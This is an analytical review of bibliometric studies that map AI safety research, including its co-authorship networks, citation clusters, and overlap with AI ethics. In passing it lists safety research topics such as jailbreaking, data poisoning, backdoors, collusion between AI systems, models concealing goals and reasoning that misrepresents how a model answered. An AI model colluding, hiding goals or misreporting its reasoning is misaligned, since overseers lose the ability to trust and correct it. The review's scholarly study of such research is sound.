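The students compiled the list by hand because they wanted it to represent what practitioners regard as the canon. They started with landmark papers, then found more through X, LessWrong and the Alignment Forum (a curated site for alignment research) and by searching Google Scholar for prominent researchers. They then compared the result with four reading lists: LessWrong's "Best Of" selections on AI safety, the recommended materials of the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley, Boaz Barak's AI safety syllabus at Harvard, and the references in Dan Hendrycks's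 textbook *Introduction to AI Safety, Ethics and Society*.

Selecting papers by hand can catch influential work that a keyword search would miss, but it also shapes the network. Searching for prominent researchers brings in several papers by the same people, who connect those papers to one another, so their central position is partly a result of the search. The canon also favours large teams. Its published totals work out to about nine different authors per paper, compared with 3.2 in Roytburg and Miller's collection.

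Over 95% of the authors belong to a single component, meaning that a chain of co-authors connects any two of them. Large teams and a few recurring names can produce such a component without the densely connected community that the students infer from it, because one shared author joins two whole teams. Connecting all 200 papers takes only 199 such overlaps, and a person with 20 papers supplies 19 of them.

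The students' weight of 1/√(*n* − 1) for each link reduces the influence of large teams without removing it. A paper with *n* authors gives each author *n* − 1 links, so it adds √(*n* − 1) to that author's total. That is 1 for a two-author paper, 3 for ten authors and 7 for fifty. The students call this Newman's weighting, but Newman's formula has no square root, so under it each co-authored paper adds 1 to each author's total. Neither version changes the size of the largest component, which depends only on whether links exist.

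### People with several affiliations

The students found that authors with more than one affiliation across their papers make up less than 10% of the network but over 60% of the authors above the 75th percentile of betweenness. Most of these multi-affiliation authors moved between sectors in mid-career. The students conclude that a small group of such researchers keeps the field connected.

Both percentages can be right only if more than five in six of the 1,815 authors have a betweenness of zero. The 75th percentile is then also zero, and far fewer than a quarter of the authors lie above it. If a full quarter did, that would be about 454 authors, and 60% of them would be 272 people, or 15% of the network, which is too many for both percentages to hold.

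Such a large tie is plausible because anyone with a single paper scores zero. Their co-authors are all directly linked to one another, so no shortest path needs to pass through them. Authors also usually need at least two papers to show two affiliations. These requirements would produce a strong association between changing sector and scoring above zero, even if changing sector did nothing for anyone's position.

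The students report that the pattern holds at every threshold. But a higher threshold tends to select people with more papers, who have also had more chances to appear under a new employer. A better test would compare the betweenness of authors who changed sector with that of authors who stayed and had the same number of papers.

### Trade between sectors

In a second network, each point is an institution. A paper with *a* authors from one institution and *b* from another gives their link a weight of ln(1 + *ab*), so ten authors split evenly produce a higher weight (3.3) than ten split nine to one (2.3). The largest component contains 95.6% of the institutions. Elite universities lead in eigenvector centrality, which ranks an institution highly if its partners also rank highly. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind produced the most papers but rank much lower, which the students attribute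 to more insular research.

The assortativity coefficient for this network is 0.087. If it compares types of institution, as the students' discussion implies, then universities, companies and non-profits work with one another almost as often as they would by chance. But every link joins two different institutions, so the coefficient describes only work that already crosses institutional boundaries. A paper written entirely inside Anthropic presumably adds no link, although such papers are the reason for calling the company insular.

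The students argue that dense clusters of similar institutions, with ties between the clusters, would be unexpected in a fully unified field. That may be true, but their evidence for the clusters is mainly visual, and a unified field would also produce a coefficient near zero if researchers chose co-authors without regard to where they worked. Co-authorship between a university and a company also doesn't show the difference in methods and aims that a trading zone requires.

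The groups are sectors, so the result provides almost no evidence about disciplines. The students do not report a calculation by discipline, but the list of papers is public, so someone could label each author by department or earlier publications and recalculate the coefficient.

They have probably continued the project. *A World in which AI Evaluates AI*, the abstract of a conference talk in August 2026, describes a similar network and calls AI safety a "space between fields". It adds governments to the trading partners and now describes the researchers who connect the academic and commercial worlds as having "hybrid credentials". The talk also covers how technical experiments make speculative risks tangible, and it examines job advertisements for AI safety positions. Unlike author lists, job advertisements could show what expertise employers want. The abstract gives no results by discipline.

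### What readers thought was missing

Most of the criticism on LessWrong concerned the corpus. One commenter said that MATS, a fellowship programme that pairs new researchers with established mentors, had alone contributed to about 185 papers. Similar programmes might bring the total to 400 or 500. The commenter also suspected that some of the universities' apparent importance came from these programmes, because the programmes borrow mentors from other institutions. The students agreed to check, and added that fellows might also list their graduate programme as their affiliation, which would make work done close to industry count as academic.

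Another commenter, Josh L, objected that the students' selection reflected the tastes of a few curators. About 5,000 works cite *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* alone, and even a strict filter would leave a much larger and different set of works. Josh L recommended a citation network as a complement.

Anna Thieser, one of the students, replied that every purposive sample is opinionated, which was why they had asked for comments. They had considered using citations but found no convincing way to adjust for age in a fast-moving field of posts and preprints. They had also considered quantitative criteria for choosing the corpus, but worried that keywords would misrepresent a fragmented, interdisciplinary field. They plan to repeat the analysis on a larger corpus and add a comparison case, perhaps research on AI capabilities or on the design of blockchain mechanisms. Without a comparison, nobody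 can tell whether AI safety depends more than other technical fields on people who change sector.

The hand-picked canon is a bigger problem for questions about disciplines than for questions about sectors. Lawyers and economists enter it mainly by writing something that alignment researchers read. It therefore omits those who study AI risk without reaching that audience, and the few it includes are probably the best connected in their profession. A larger corpus assembled from fellowship programmes would add many alignment papers but might not remove this bias.

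### Forum posts and preprints grouped by their text

In *Understanding AI alignment research*, Kirchner, Smith and colleagues (2022) had earlier used a far larger collection that included blogs, interviews, wikis and a newsletter. They mapped only its two biggest sources, 2,138 Alignment Forum posts and 707 preprints. They describe a young field that was growing quickly, from fewer than 20 items a year in 2017 to over 400.

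The researchers used a language model called SPECTER to compute a 768-number embedding of each title and abstract, or of the title and first few paragraphs if a forum post had no abstract. They then grouped the texts with k-means, an algorithm that starts with a chosen number of provisional centres, assigns each text to the nearest one, moves each centre to the average of its texts, and repeats the last two steps until the groups settle.

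The researchers chose five groups and acknowledge that the number is partly subjective. K-means would return five groups even if the texts had no natural divisions. To name each group, they looked at who had written the most in it, then checked the name against the group's most frequent words. The shares below are calculated from their counts.

| Group | Texts | Share | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|
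| Alignment foundations | 988 | 31% | Basic concepts and formal theory |
| Value alignment | 670 | 21% | Finding out what people prefer and keeping AI from acting against it |
| Tool alignment | 593 | 19% | Systems that turn an input into an output, such as language models |
| Agent alignment | 567 | 18% | Systems that take actions in an environment |
| AI governance | 383 | 12% | Political, economic, military and ethical aspects of advanced AI |

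The counts add up to 3,201, which is 356 more than the two sources should contain. Kirchner and colleagues do not explain the difference.

Governance is the smallest group. The researchers class it as theoretical work, together with alignment foundations and value alignment, because all three appear mainly on the Alignment Forum, whereas agent and tool alignment appear mainly as preprints. People in this collection who wrote about governance therefore often shared an outlet with alignment theorists, and some wrote about both subjects. Stuart Armstrong, the most prolific author on alignment foundations with 154 texts, is also among the top five on governance with nine. The political scientist Allan Dafoe, with 19 governance texts, is a rarer example of someone from another discipline.

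The collection could not have included much more governance research because of how it was assembled. The researchers took preprints mostly from existing alignment bibliographies and removed papers on other subjects. They did not search law reviews or policy journals, and they left the reports they had gathered out of the map. The word cloud that appears to represent the governance group mixes "policy" and "governance" with general terms such as "research", "AGI" and "scenario", so the group may also include general discussion about the future of AI. Economics has no group of its own.

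Kirchner and colleagues do not measure how close governance is to the technical groups. *A descriptive, not prescriptive, overview of current AI*, the version they posted on the Alignment Forum, describes alignment foundations as "largely disconnected" from agent and tool alignment. That judgement rests on a plot that reduces 768 dimensions to two, and long distances in such plots are unreliable. Average similarities between the groups would have been better evidence. The researchers also warn that texts in one group need not share a method or a research agenda.

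In a side experiment, Kirchner and colleagues measured the distance between alignment and the rest of AI research more directly. They trained a classifier to distinguish their alignment preprints from 1,679 other preprints that these cite. Given a random pair with one of each, it would score the alignment paper higher three times out of four, compared with half the time by chance. Alignment preprints were therefore recognisable but not sharply different from the work they built on. The researchers then used the classifier to pick out further papers from the AI section of the preprint server, and the five groups remained after these were added. Because the new papers all came from a computer science category, this check was unlikely to reveal a neglected discipline.

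### How citation clusters form

Citations can group papers without anyone first choosing a canon. CSET's *Map of Science* (2023), which opened in October 2021, sorts hundreds of millions of publications into clusters whose members cite one another unusually often. The quantity it seeks to maximise is modularity, which in its standard form is

Q = Σ (eᵢᵢ − aᵢ²)

Modularity is the numerator of Newman's assortativity coefficient, with the clusters as the groups. If two clusters each have half of the link ends and 90% of citations stay inside a cluster, the modularity is 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4.

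Newman's coefficient uses known groups, such as departments, while the clustering algorithm searches for the groups that give the highest value. The algorithm draws boundaries where citations are rare, so rare citations between two clusters are weak evidence that their researchers are insular.

The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), the part of CSET that maintains the map, describes the current procedure in its *Documentation*. ETO uses the Leiden algorithm, which involves chance, so two runs can put the same paper in different clusters. ETO therefore runs it five times and keeps only the citation links whose two papers land in the same cluster in at least three runs. It then runs the algorithm again on those links, breaks up clusters of fewer than 50 papers, and moves their papers to the clusters they are most strongly connected to.

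A paper must be more than 1,000 days old to help define a cluster, and ETO last redrew the clusters in 2025. The cutoff therefore fell in early 2023 or before, and later papers, including most research on current language models, were sorted into clusters that older papers had defined. Each paper also belongs to only one cluster. If a new paper on liability for AI accidents cites eleven works from a legal cluster and ten from a robustness cluster, it goes to the legal cluster, whose list of members does not show the paper's link to robustness.

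*Use of diverse data sources to control which topics emerge* (2024) reports that maps based on citations or text group research on diseases well but scatter research on geographical places. Governance research may be scattered too, since lawyers, economists and political scientists can all study governance while citing mainly their own literatures. If so, the lack of a governance cluster would not show that governance research is missing.

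### Eight clusters and one that failed the test

Helen Toner and Ashwin Acharya of CSET used an earlier version of the map, based on citations alone, for their 2022 brief on robustness, interpretability and reward learning. They found 42 clusters in which at least 5% of papers matched their keywords and at least half were AI papers. After reading 20 to 30 titles from each, they kept 13 clusters. They then used random samples to estimate the share of relevant papers in each, and dropped every cluster below 40%.

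The eight remaining clusters held 15,197 papers, compared with over 1.9 million in all the AI clusters, so Toner and Acharya suggest that safety may make up less than 1% of AI research. The three robustness clusters had 6,154 papers, the two on interpretability 5,004 and the three on reward learning 4,039. One cluster on adversarial examples, inputs designed to make a system fail, accounted for 29% of the total. The estimates of relevance are rough, and one reward learning cluster is put at 81% in the main text and 56% in the appendix.

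Reward learning, where a system infers what people want instead of receiving a fixed goal, is the area closest to alignment. All three of its clusters were in human-robot interaction research. Toner and Acharya found that much of this work had other motives, such as making robots more responsive to individual users, and they considered it an awkward fit with AI safety. They also excluded studies of how people react to different robots, where psychologists may be easiest to find.

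The most informative cluster for a study of disciplines was excluded. It had 1,268 papers on the risks and future of AI, including philosophy, futurism and some technical safety research. An estimated 41% of its papers were relevant, just above the cutoff, but fewer than half counted as AI papers. Excluding clusters on that basis tends to remove those in which computer scientists and other scholars cite one another.

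*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* belongs to this cluster, where the most-cited other works are Ray Kurzweil's *The Singularity Is Near*, Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* and the roboticist Hans Moravec's *Mind Children*. The paper recast philosophical worries as engineering problems, yet it had closer citation ties to general writing about AI's future than to the clusters where engineers worked on robustness and reward learning. This may be because many of those engineers were solving similar problems for their own reasons and had no need to cite a safety agenda. But a paper can be assigned to only one cluster, so its placement does not show how often they cited it. The brief does not report the number of citations between this cluster and the eight technical ones, which would show that.

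### Broader counts and missing disciplines

ETO later trained a classifier to identify individual safety papers under a much broader definition. ETO's *The state of global AI safety research* estimated about 30,000 papers from 2017 to 2022, and its *Still a drop in the bucket* estimated about 45,000 from 2018 to 2023. Both put safety at about 2% of AI research. American institutions produced 11,829 safety papers from 2019 to 2024, according to ETO's latest figures in *AI safety*. This was 21% of the total, which implies roughly 56,000 papers overall.

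The rise from under 1% to 2% mostly cannot be read as growth, because ETO changed both its method and what it counts as AI safety research. The prominent clusters under its definition include algorithmic fairness and gender bias as well as data poisoning. Fairness and bias research falls on the ethics side of the safety–ethics divide, for which Roytburg and Miller report homophily of 83.1%. A count that merges the two sides cannot measure contact between them, and it could rise through fairness research alone.

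Autumn Toney and Emelia Probasco used a different label, "trustworthy AI", with keywords from a risk framework by the US standards agency NIST. ETO's *Who cares about trust?* reports that they found 18 clusters in which at least a quarter of the papers matched these keywords, with 29,858 papers from the previous five years. CSET's *Who Cares About Trust* highlights three of these clusters, on adversarial attacks, explainable AI and federated learning, a way of training a model without pooling the data. The first two are the closest successors of the largest robustness and interpretability clusters in the 2022 brief. Much of the same technical literature can therefore count as AI safety in one study and trustworthy AI in another, even if there has been no new contact between researchers.

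Other researchers have since sorted safety and governance papers by subject. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025), which lists Toner and Acharya's brief as a predecessor, focuses on AI systems in use. It notes that a recent classification by Delaney and colleagues covers only technical safety research done before deployment.

ETO changed how it builds the map in December 2025. Under the old method, a single citation could put a paper in a cluster on an unrelated theme, so ETO now combines citations with similarity of titles and abstracts. According to ETO's *Big changes to the Map of Science*, the nearly 92,000 new clusters do not correspond one-to-one to the old ones. Comparing an old safety cluster with a new one therefore cannot show whether safety and governance have moved closer together. Two papers may also now share a cluster because their wording is similar, even if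 neither cites the other.

Neither the 2022 brief nor ETO's safety counts break the papers down by discipline. The map does label clusters by discipline, and since July 2026 anyone can download these labels with the public dataset described in ETO's *Documentation*. ETO identifies the three most relevant disciplines for each paper, then labels each cluster with the three that appear most often among its papers. Because the labels don't include percentages, a cluster with philosophy in third place might contain hundreds of philosophical papers or only a handful. The labels also describe the papers' subjects, not their authors' training. Measuring the mix would require the scores of the individual papers, which could be used to calculate the disciplinary diversity of each safety cluster and compare it with that of AI clusters of similar size.

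## Shared problems and vocabulary in AI safety and AI ethics: 3,550 papers

Roytburg and Miller's conclusion about social barriers depends on an overlap of themes between AI safety and AI ethics that they did not measure. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh looked for that overlap in the papers themselves. Their first version, from March 2026, covered 3,550 papers, and a revision in October 2026 covers 3,555. They find that both fields study several of the same problems, usually for different reasons, and suggest that the two literatures may be growing more alike. The shared problems are real, although their apparent size depends on one annotator's judgement, and the evidence for convergence is much weaker.

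### Ethics by conference, safety by laboratory

The ethics papers are the complete proceedings of FAccT (942 papers) and AIES (833 papers) since 2018. AI safety has no such conferences, so Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh took 383 papers from their earlier literature review and collected another 1,397 from 35 laboratories and other organisations and from individual researchers, for a total of 1,780. They give July 9, 2025 as the cutoff, but some of the ethics papers they cite come from the AIES proceedings of October 2025.

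In the earlier review, *AI Safety for Everyone*, Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025) argued that AI safety is much broader than the study of existential risk. In November 2023, they searched Web of Science and Scopus, two databases of mainly peer-reviewed work. A paper had to combine a term for AI or machine learning with a word beginning with "safe", "robust" or "align", and contain a term for a stage of a system's life, such as "train" or "deploy". The search produced 2,666 papers, and a search outward from 11 influential papers added 117. They then removed papers that were not mainly about AI, gave no safety motive, or applied only to one narrow domain.

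"Robust" has long been a common word in machine learning, so it brought in a lot of research that has little to do with the dispute between safety and ethics. The most common of the review's eight risk types was noise and outliers, which includes work on classifiers trained with wrong labels. The rarest was undesirable behaviour, which includes the papers on existential risk and on corrigibility (whether a system lets people correct it or shut it down). About a fifth of the safety corpus comes from this review.

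The 35 organisations include Anthropic, OpenAI and Redwood Research, but also RAND, the Centre for the Governance of AI and the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative. Because the safety side includes policy institutes, governance was likely to appear as a concern shared with ethics. The annotated data are public, so someone could repeat the count without these institutes.

Ethics papers are also identified by conference and safety papers by laboratory, so a paper by a Google DeepMind researcher at FAccT fits both definitions. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh removed duplicates but kept the complete ethics proceedings, so they presumably counted such a paper as ethics. One of their examples of overlap is a mathematical account of explanation in mechanistic interpretability, the study of how a network computes its answers. It counts as ethics because it appeared at AIES, but interpretability researchers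 may simply have chosen to publish there, in which case the overlap would be one community publishing in two places.

Another decision has the opposite effect, because it removes some of the papers most likely to belong to both fields. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh excluded "sociotechnical AI safety", a recent effort to bring social science into safety research, because they found it unclear what the term covers in practice.

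Other researchers have drawn the boundary between AI safety and AI ethics in ways that would make comparing them almost meaningless. *AI safety: state of the field through quantitative lens* (2020) treats AI ethics, fairness and privacy as topics within AI safety. Its search terms for AI ethics include "existential risk" and "superintelligence", and its search for value alignment finds only papers that also contain the word "ethics".

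### Words that belong to one field

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh began with a term co-occurrence map. Each point is a term, and a link joins two terms that appear in the same title or abstract. A term counts once per paper and must appear in at least four papers. An algorithm then groups strongly linked terms. The researchers also grouped the papers with BERTopic.

The researchers used both methods to help draft categories for the later coding, but considered the results too coarse to support findings. They do not report what share of BERTopic's groups contain papers from both fields. Comparing that share with the share after randomly shuffling the field labels would have been a simple way to measure common topics.

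For individual words they used a log-odds ratio. In its basic form it is

w = ln { [f(E) / (n(E) − f(E))] / [f(S) / (n(S) − f(S))] }

where f is the number of times the word appears in the ethics (E) or safety (S) texts and n is the total number of words there. If a word appears 200 times per 100,000 words in ethics and 20 times in safety, the ratio inside the logarithm is about 10 and *w* is about 2.3. A word that is equally common in both fields scores zero, and a typical safety word has a negative score. The basic formula gives an infinite score to any word that one side never uses, even if the other side uses it only twice. Monroe and colleagues, whose method Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh follow, therefore add a correction for rare words.

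The words found almost only in ethics papers concern racial disparity, injustice, facial recognition and recourse (a person's ability to challenge or change an automated decision). Words for catastrophic risks, technical bugs, backdoor attacks and inputs unlike the training data appear only in safety papers. The topics identified by hand-coding divide in a similar way. Ethics researchers study the algorithmic management of workers, unequal climate effects and data collection without consent. Safety researchers study malicious outsiders who tamper with an agent's rewards, collusion between AI systems, and written reasoning that misrepresents how a model reached its answer.

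The two fields also use different remedies. Participatory design, in which the people affected by a system help to shape it, rarely appears in the safety papers, and few ethics papers analyse the circuits inside a network. But these contrasts are sometimes overstated. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh list machine unlearning, which removes the influence of particular data from a trained model, as exclusive to safety, but later include it among the remedies the fields share.

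Papers can use the same word for different things. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh found one paper on the "alignment" of per-token gradients, the quantities that determine how training changes a model, and another on the alignment between a model's decisions and people's. A word count would register a match between them.

### Coding risks and remedies by hand

To compare the problems the two fields address, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh wrote a detailed list of categories for each field and refined it over three rounds. The ethics list has 60 risks and 79 remedies, and the safety list has 56 risks and 70 remedies. One of them read the title and abstract of every paper in random order and assigned each paper up to three categories, first from its own field's list and then from both lists combined, shuffling the categories each time. An overlap is a paper that receives a category from the other field's list.

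They highlight seven risks that both fields address:

| Shared risk | Emphasis in ethics papers | Emphasis in safety papers |
|---|---|---|
| Lack of interpretability | Explanations that are missing or useless to the person affected | Understanding, monitoring and controlling a model from the inside |
| Misspecified requirements and capabilities | Failed communication between people and AI, and biases that emerge in use | Poor understanding of how a system works or should work |
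| Unreliable benchmarks and results | Fairness and equitable outcomes | Poor performance, misuse and uncontrollable capabilities |
| Weak governance | Liability and accountability | Robustness and reliability over a system's life |
| Lack of data transparency | Provenance, copyright and abusive content | Memorisation, capabilities and generalisation |
| Changes in the data | Loss of fairness | Loss of performance |
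| Malicious use | Unethical commands and, recently, jailbreaking | Jailbreaking and data poisoning |

Researchers in AI safety and AI ethics can use interpretability for very different purposes. Someone whose loan application an algorithm rejects needs to know what would change the outcome, and an explanation can help with that without describing the model's internal computation. A safety researcher checking whether a model is concealing a goal needs to understand that computation, and the answer may not have to make sense to a layperson. Both fields use saliency maps, which mark the parts of an input that most influenced the output, but better analysis of a model's internal circuits would not necessarily help the loan applicant.

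Benchmarks are closer to being one shared problem. Researchers in both fields object to tests that leak into training data or use unsuitable metrics, and both would benefit from a better account of what a test score proves. On governance, the two fields can see the same policy differently. Safety researchers tend to examine open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, as a route to misuse, while ethics researchers ask who is liable and, in some cases, who controls AI and can afford to use it.

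Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh consider human values the most striking overlap among the remedies. Ethics researchers develop ways to elicit the values of different groups, and safety researchers develop ways for a system to infer people's preferences from their behaviour or feedback. Other common remedies include defences against attacks and misuse, better interaction between people and AI, explanation methods, and mathematical work on how AI systems function.

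Economics is almost absent from both the AI safety and the AI ethics papers. The tables of categories have 843 entries for bias in automated decision-making, but only 15 for wage polarisation, job displacement and mass unemployment combined. These counts are little evidence of how interested economists are in AI, since they mostly publish elsewhere.

### How large is the overlap?

The list of the seven most common overlaps does not show that the overlap is large, because any two collections of papers would yield such a list. The study's most useful figures come later and cover the roughly 95% of papers that neither take up the other field's positions nor combine its concerns with their own. Among these, 17% of the categories assigned to ethics papers come from the safety list, and 28% of those assigned to safety papers come from the ethics list.

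The two percentages add up to 45. They would add up to 100 if papers in both fields drew on each list equally often, and to zero if the fields were completely separate. The fields therefore have distinct subjects but overlap substantially.

The sum depends partly on how the lists are written, because some ethics and safety categories mean nearly the same thing. Suppose an ethics abstract describes a fairness benchmark that gives inconsistent results. The ethics list includes "unreliability of AI benchmarks", and the safety list includes "benchmark inflation and reproduction crises". The abstract counts as an overlap only if the annotator chooses the safety category. Merging such pairs before coding would have avoided this problem.

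All these choices also depended on one person's judgement. Random ordering prevents the annotator's habits from drifting in step with the order of the papers, but it does not correct a constant tendency to see or miss connections. The annotator had helped write the categories and could often tell a paper's field from its title. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh acknowledge that they did not compare this coding with an independent judgement.

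They did make such a comparison for a different and simpler task, in which they and a language model scored papers on two four-point scales. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance in the same way as Newman's assortativity coefficient:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Initial agreement was only 0.48 on one scale and 0.38 on the other. Choosing up to three categories from more than a hundred is harder, so a second annotator would probably have disagreed about many individual papers. Broad contrasts, such as the concentration of fairness research at FAccT and AIES, should hold despite such disagreement, but the ranking of the shared risks and small differences between the fields might not. A second person could code a few hundred papers to check which results hold.

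### Are the two literatures converging?

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh plot the average cosine similarity between safety and ethics abstracts for each year, and it rises over time. They also compare each year's safety papers with the average embedding of the whole ethics corpus, and each year's ethics papers with the average for safety. Safety papers moved towards ethics more than ethics papers moved towards safety. The text gives no values for these trends, which appear only as lines on a graph in the appendix, and Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh say only that a convergence "may be occurring".

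Even a large rise would not establish convergence, because the average cosine between two fields also depends on how uniform each field is. Scale every embedding to length one, and let m(S) and m(E) be the averages of the safety and ethics vectors in a given year. The average cosine over all pairs of one safety paper and one ethics paper is

C(S,E) = ‖m(S)‖ ‖m(E)‖ cos θ

where θ is the angle between the two averages. The length ‖m(S)‖ is greater when safety papers resemble one another. Its square is the average cosine within safety, C(S,S), if each paper's match with itself is included. C(S,E) can therefore rise because both fields have become more uniform, while the angle between them stays the same. Dividing by the similarity within the fields removes this effect:

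cos θ = C(S,E) / √[C(S,S) × C(E,E)]

For example, if the average between the fields rises from 0.20 to 0.30 while the average within each rises from 0.30 to 0.45, the corrected value is 0.67 in both years. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh do not report the averages within each field.

The correction matters because several things could have made all AI papers more alike. For example, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh mention that AI writing tools may be making scientific prose more uniform. These tools spread only after ChatGPT's release in late 2022, so they cannot explain a rise that began earlier. They should also affect both fields, so they do not obviously explain why safety moved further.

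The shift to language models as a research subject could have a larger effect. Suppose two abstracts have a cosine similarity of 0.4 if both concern language models and 0.1 otherwise, whatever their fields. When a tenth of the papers in each field concern language models, the average similarity between the fields is 0.1 + 0.3 × 0.1² = 0.103. When the share reaches 60%, the average is 0.1 + 0.3 × 0.6² = 0.208. Similarity between the fields has doubled, but the average within each field has risen by the same amount, and neither field has adopted a problem from the other. One group could be measuring stereotypes in a model's answers while the other tests whether the model helps people build weapons.

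Both groups now study the same systems, which some would count as convergence and which could make cooperation easier. But researchers can study the same systems without asking the same questions about them. Comparing only the papers on language models, year by year, would help to show whether the questions are converging too.

Safety papers may have moved more than ethics papers because of how the corpus was built. The database search behind the earlier review ended in November 2023, so later safety papers must come from the chosen organisations and researchers, while ethics papers come from the same two conferences throughout. A laboratory's paper on evaluating chatbots may read more like a FAccT paper than an older study of noisy labels does. If so, safety would seem to approach ethics as the mix of sources changed. It is unclear how much the mix changed, because the organisations also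 supplied papers from before 2023. Repeating the calculation without the 383 papers from the review would show whether the movement remains.

### Four modes of engagement

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh also examine how each paper treats the other field. In radical confrontation, authors try to discredit the other side. In disengagement, authors do not take up the other side's positions. In compartmentalised coexistence, authors place both fields' concerns side by side without discussing where they conflict. In critical bridging, authors discuss the conflicts openly while looking for work the fields can do together.

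OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna scored the full texts of 3,536 papers on two scales from 1 to 4. Engagement measures how directly a paper discusses the other field's positions, and integration measures how far it brings the two fields' concerns together. A score of 3 or 4 counts as high. The disengagement percentages are calculated from the other three.

| Mode | Engagement | Integration | Ethics papers | Safety papers |
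|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disengagement | Low | Low | 96.0% | 94.8% |
| Radical confrontation | High | Low | 1.5% | 0.3% |
| Compartmentalised coexistence | Low | High | 1.4% | 2.7% |
| Critical bridging | High | High | 1.2% | 2.1% |

Only 163 papers fall outside disengagement: 72 in coexistence, 59 in bridging and 32 in confrontation. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh checked all 172 papers that the model first placed in these three modes, and 100 of the rest. Where they disagreed with the model, they read its reasons and changed their own score if persuaded. Kappa then rose to 0.68 for engagement and 0.62 for integration, but their revised scores were no longer independent of the model's. The sample of 100 is also too small to find most missed cases. Even if it contained no errors, up to about 3% of the other disengaged papers, or roughly 100, could be misclassified.

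Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh define "disengagement" as a deliberate refusal to discuss the tensions between the fields, but they put any paper that scores low on both scales in this group. Low scores don't establish that an omission was deliberate. Someone who proves a theorem about fair rankings, for example, has no particular reason to discuss superintelligence. Nobody has reported the same scores for other neighbouring fields, such as computer vision and robotics, so it is not clear whether 95% is unusual. A more straightforward result is that 75% of ethics papers and 60% of safety papers never refer to the other field.

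When researchers engage with the other field, it is often over values. About 31% of bridging papers and of confrontational papers propose normative or moral reasoning, compared with 10% of disengaged papers. A bridging paper may use a safety technique such as reward modelling to address the ethical question of whose values a system should follow, while a confrontational paper may deny that contested values can be combined into a single target. None of the 91 papers in these two groups proposes robustness and adversarial resilience as a remedy, though a fifth of disengaged papers do.

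Papers that attack the other field use its vocabulary almost as much as papers that cooperate with it. Ethics papers in the confrontation group take 30% of their categories from the safety list, close to the 33% to 39% for ethics papers that integrate the fields. The corresponding figures for safety papers are 57% for confrontation and 56% to 61% for integration. Topic overlap would therefore hardly show whether a paper integrates the fields or attacks the other one.

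### Shared topics without contact

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh chose to connect problems partly because they doubt it is feasible to connect communities with different priorities and sources of funding. They expect work on common problems to bring the communities closer eventually, though they cannot test this with their data.

They see the largest opportunity in evaluating AI systems. Some ethics researchers complain that benchmarks often do not define what they measure. In safety research, Levinstein and Herrmann found that probes meant to detect whether a model represents a sentence as true may instead detect features such as negation. Both objections concern whether a measurement is valid, and a common standard of evidence could answer them. Another language model coded about three-quarters of the papers outside disengagement in each field as raising such questions, but nobody checked its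 coding independently.

Researchers can find the same problem independently because they often respond to the same event. When a company releases a language model, one team may test it for stereotypes and another for jailbreaks, and both may discover that small changes in wording alter the score. Each team may then cite different literature on test validity and give the problem a different name.

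The shared topics are therefore compatible with the 83.1% homophily that Roytburg and Miller report, but they do not show that social barriers cause the separation. The two studies describe different populations, since Roytburg and Miller drew both fields from the same conferences. Neither study records why authors chose their collaborators, and Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh list the effect of disciplinary composition as an open question.

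A more direct test would take pairs of papers on nearly the same subject, one from each field, and check how often the two share an author, cite each other or cite the same earlier work. These rates could then be compared with the rates for equally similar pairs from within a single field. If contact were much rarer across the fields, a lack of common interests could not explain the difference. Neither study makes this comparison.

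## Which disciplines write AI papers on social questions: 101,919 arXiv papers

The two studies that compare AI safety with AI ethics separate papers by subject but do not record their authors' disciplines. Markus, Gilardi and Stetsenko (2025), in *Societal AI Research Has Become Less Interdisciplinary*, infer each author's discipline but treat safety, fairness, privacy and public health as one broad subject. The researchers, two political scientists and a computational linguist in Zurich, asked whether interdisciplinary teams are the reason technical AI papers address social questions. They found that these teams are more likely to write about such questions, but that teams made up only of computer scientists now produce most of this work. Both findings are probably right, although one type of team accounts for nearly all of the change over time.

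### Labelling authors by their earlier papers

The papers date from 2014 to 2024 and come from arXiv, a public repository where researchers often post papers before peer review. Markus and colleagues took them from four arXiv categories: Artificial Intelligence, Computer Vision, Computational Linguistics, and Computers and Society. They chose arXiv to get work by the people who build AI systems, rather than studies of those systems in other disciplines' journals.

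The researchers labeled each author by looking up that person's earlier publications in Semantic Scholar, a database that assigns each publication a field of study. They sorted the fields into three groups: computer science and engineering, natural sciences and medicine, and social sciences and humanities. An author with at least 90% of earlier publications in one group is labeled with that group. Any other author gets two labels, for their two most frequent groups.

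Roytburg and Miller labelled authors by keywords in the same papers they were studying. Classifying authors by publication history avoids that circularity, but it reflects what people have written about, which may differ from what they trained in. The third group combines economists, lawyers and philosophers, so the results cannot show whether any one discipline has become more or less prominent.

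The labels of the authors determine the type of team:

- In a computer-science-only team, every author has only the computer science label.
- A social science team has at least one author with a social science or humanities label and nobody with a natural science or medical one.
- A natural science team has at least one author with a natural science or medical label and nobody with a social science or humanities one.
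- A three-way team has all three groups among its authors.

Markus and colleagues call the last three types interdisciplinary, but a team can be one person. A philosopher writing alone counts as an interdisciplinary team, and so does a lone computer scientist with a fifth of their papers in sociology. An economist and a physician who write together without a computer scientist fit none of the four definitions.

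The rule above also conflicts with the paper's appendix. Under the rule, lowering the threshold from 90% to 75% would give more authors a single label and so produce fewer interdisciplinary teams, but Markus and colleagues state in the appendix that lowering it produces more of them.

### Finding the societal sentences

Markus and colleagues measured "societal orientation" sentence by sentence. Two research assistants labelled 1,002 sentences as societal or not, and one of the researchers settled their disagreements. About half of the sentences were a random sample, and the rest contained keywords such as "fairness" or "misinformation". The researchers then used SciBERT, a language model for scientific text, to turn each sentence into a vector *x*, and trained a logistic regression on the vectors. It estimates the probability that a sentence is societal as

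p = 1 / (1 + e^−(b + w·x))

where training sets the weights *w* and the constant *b*. A sentence counts as societal if *p* is above 0.5. They applied this classifier to the abstract, introduction and conclusion of every paper.

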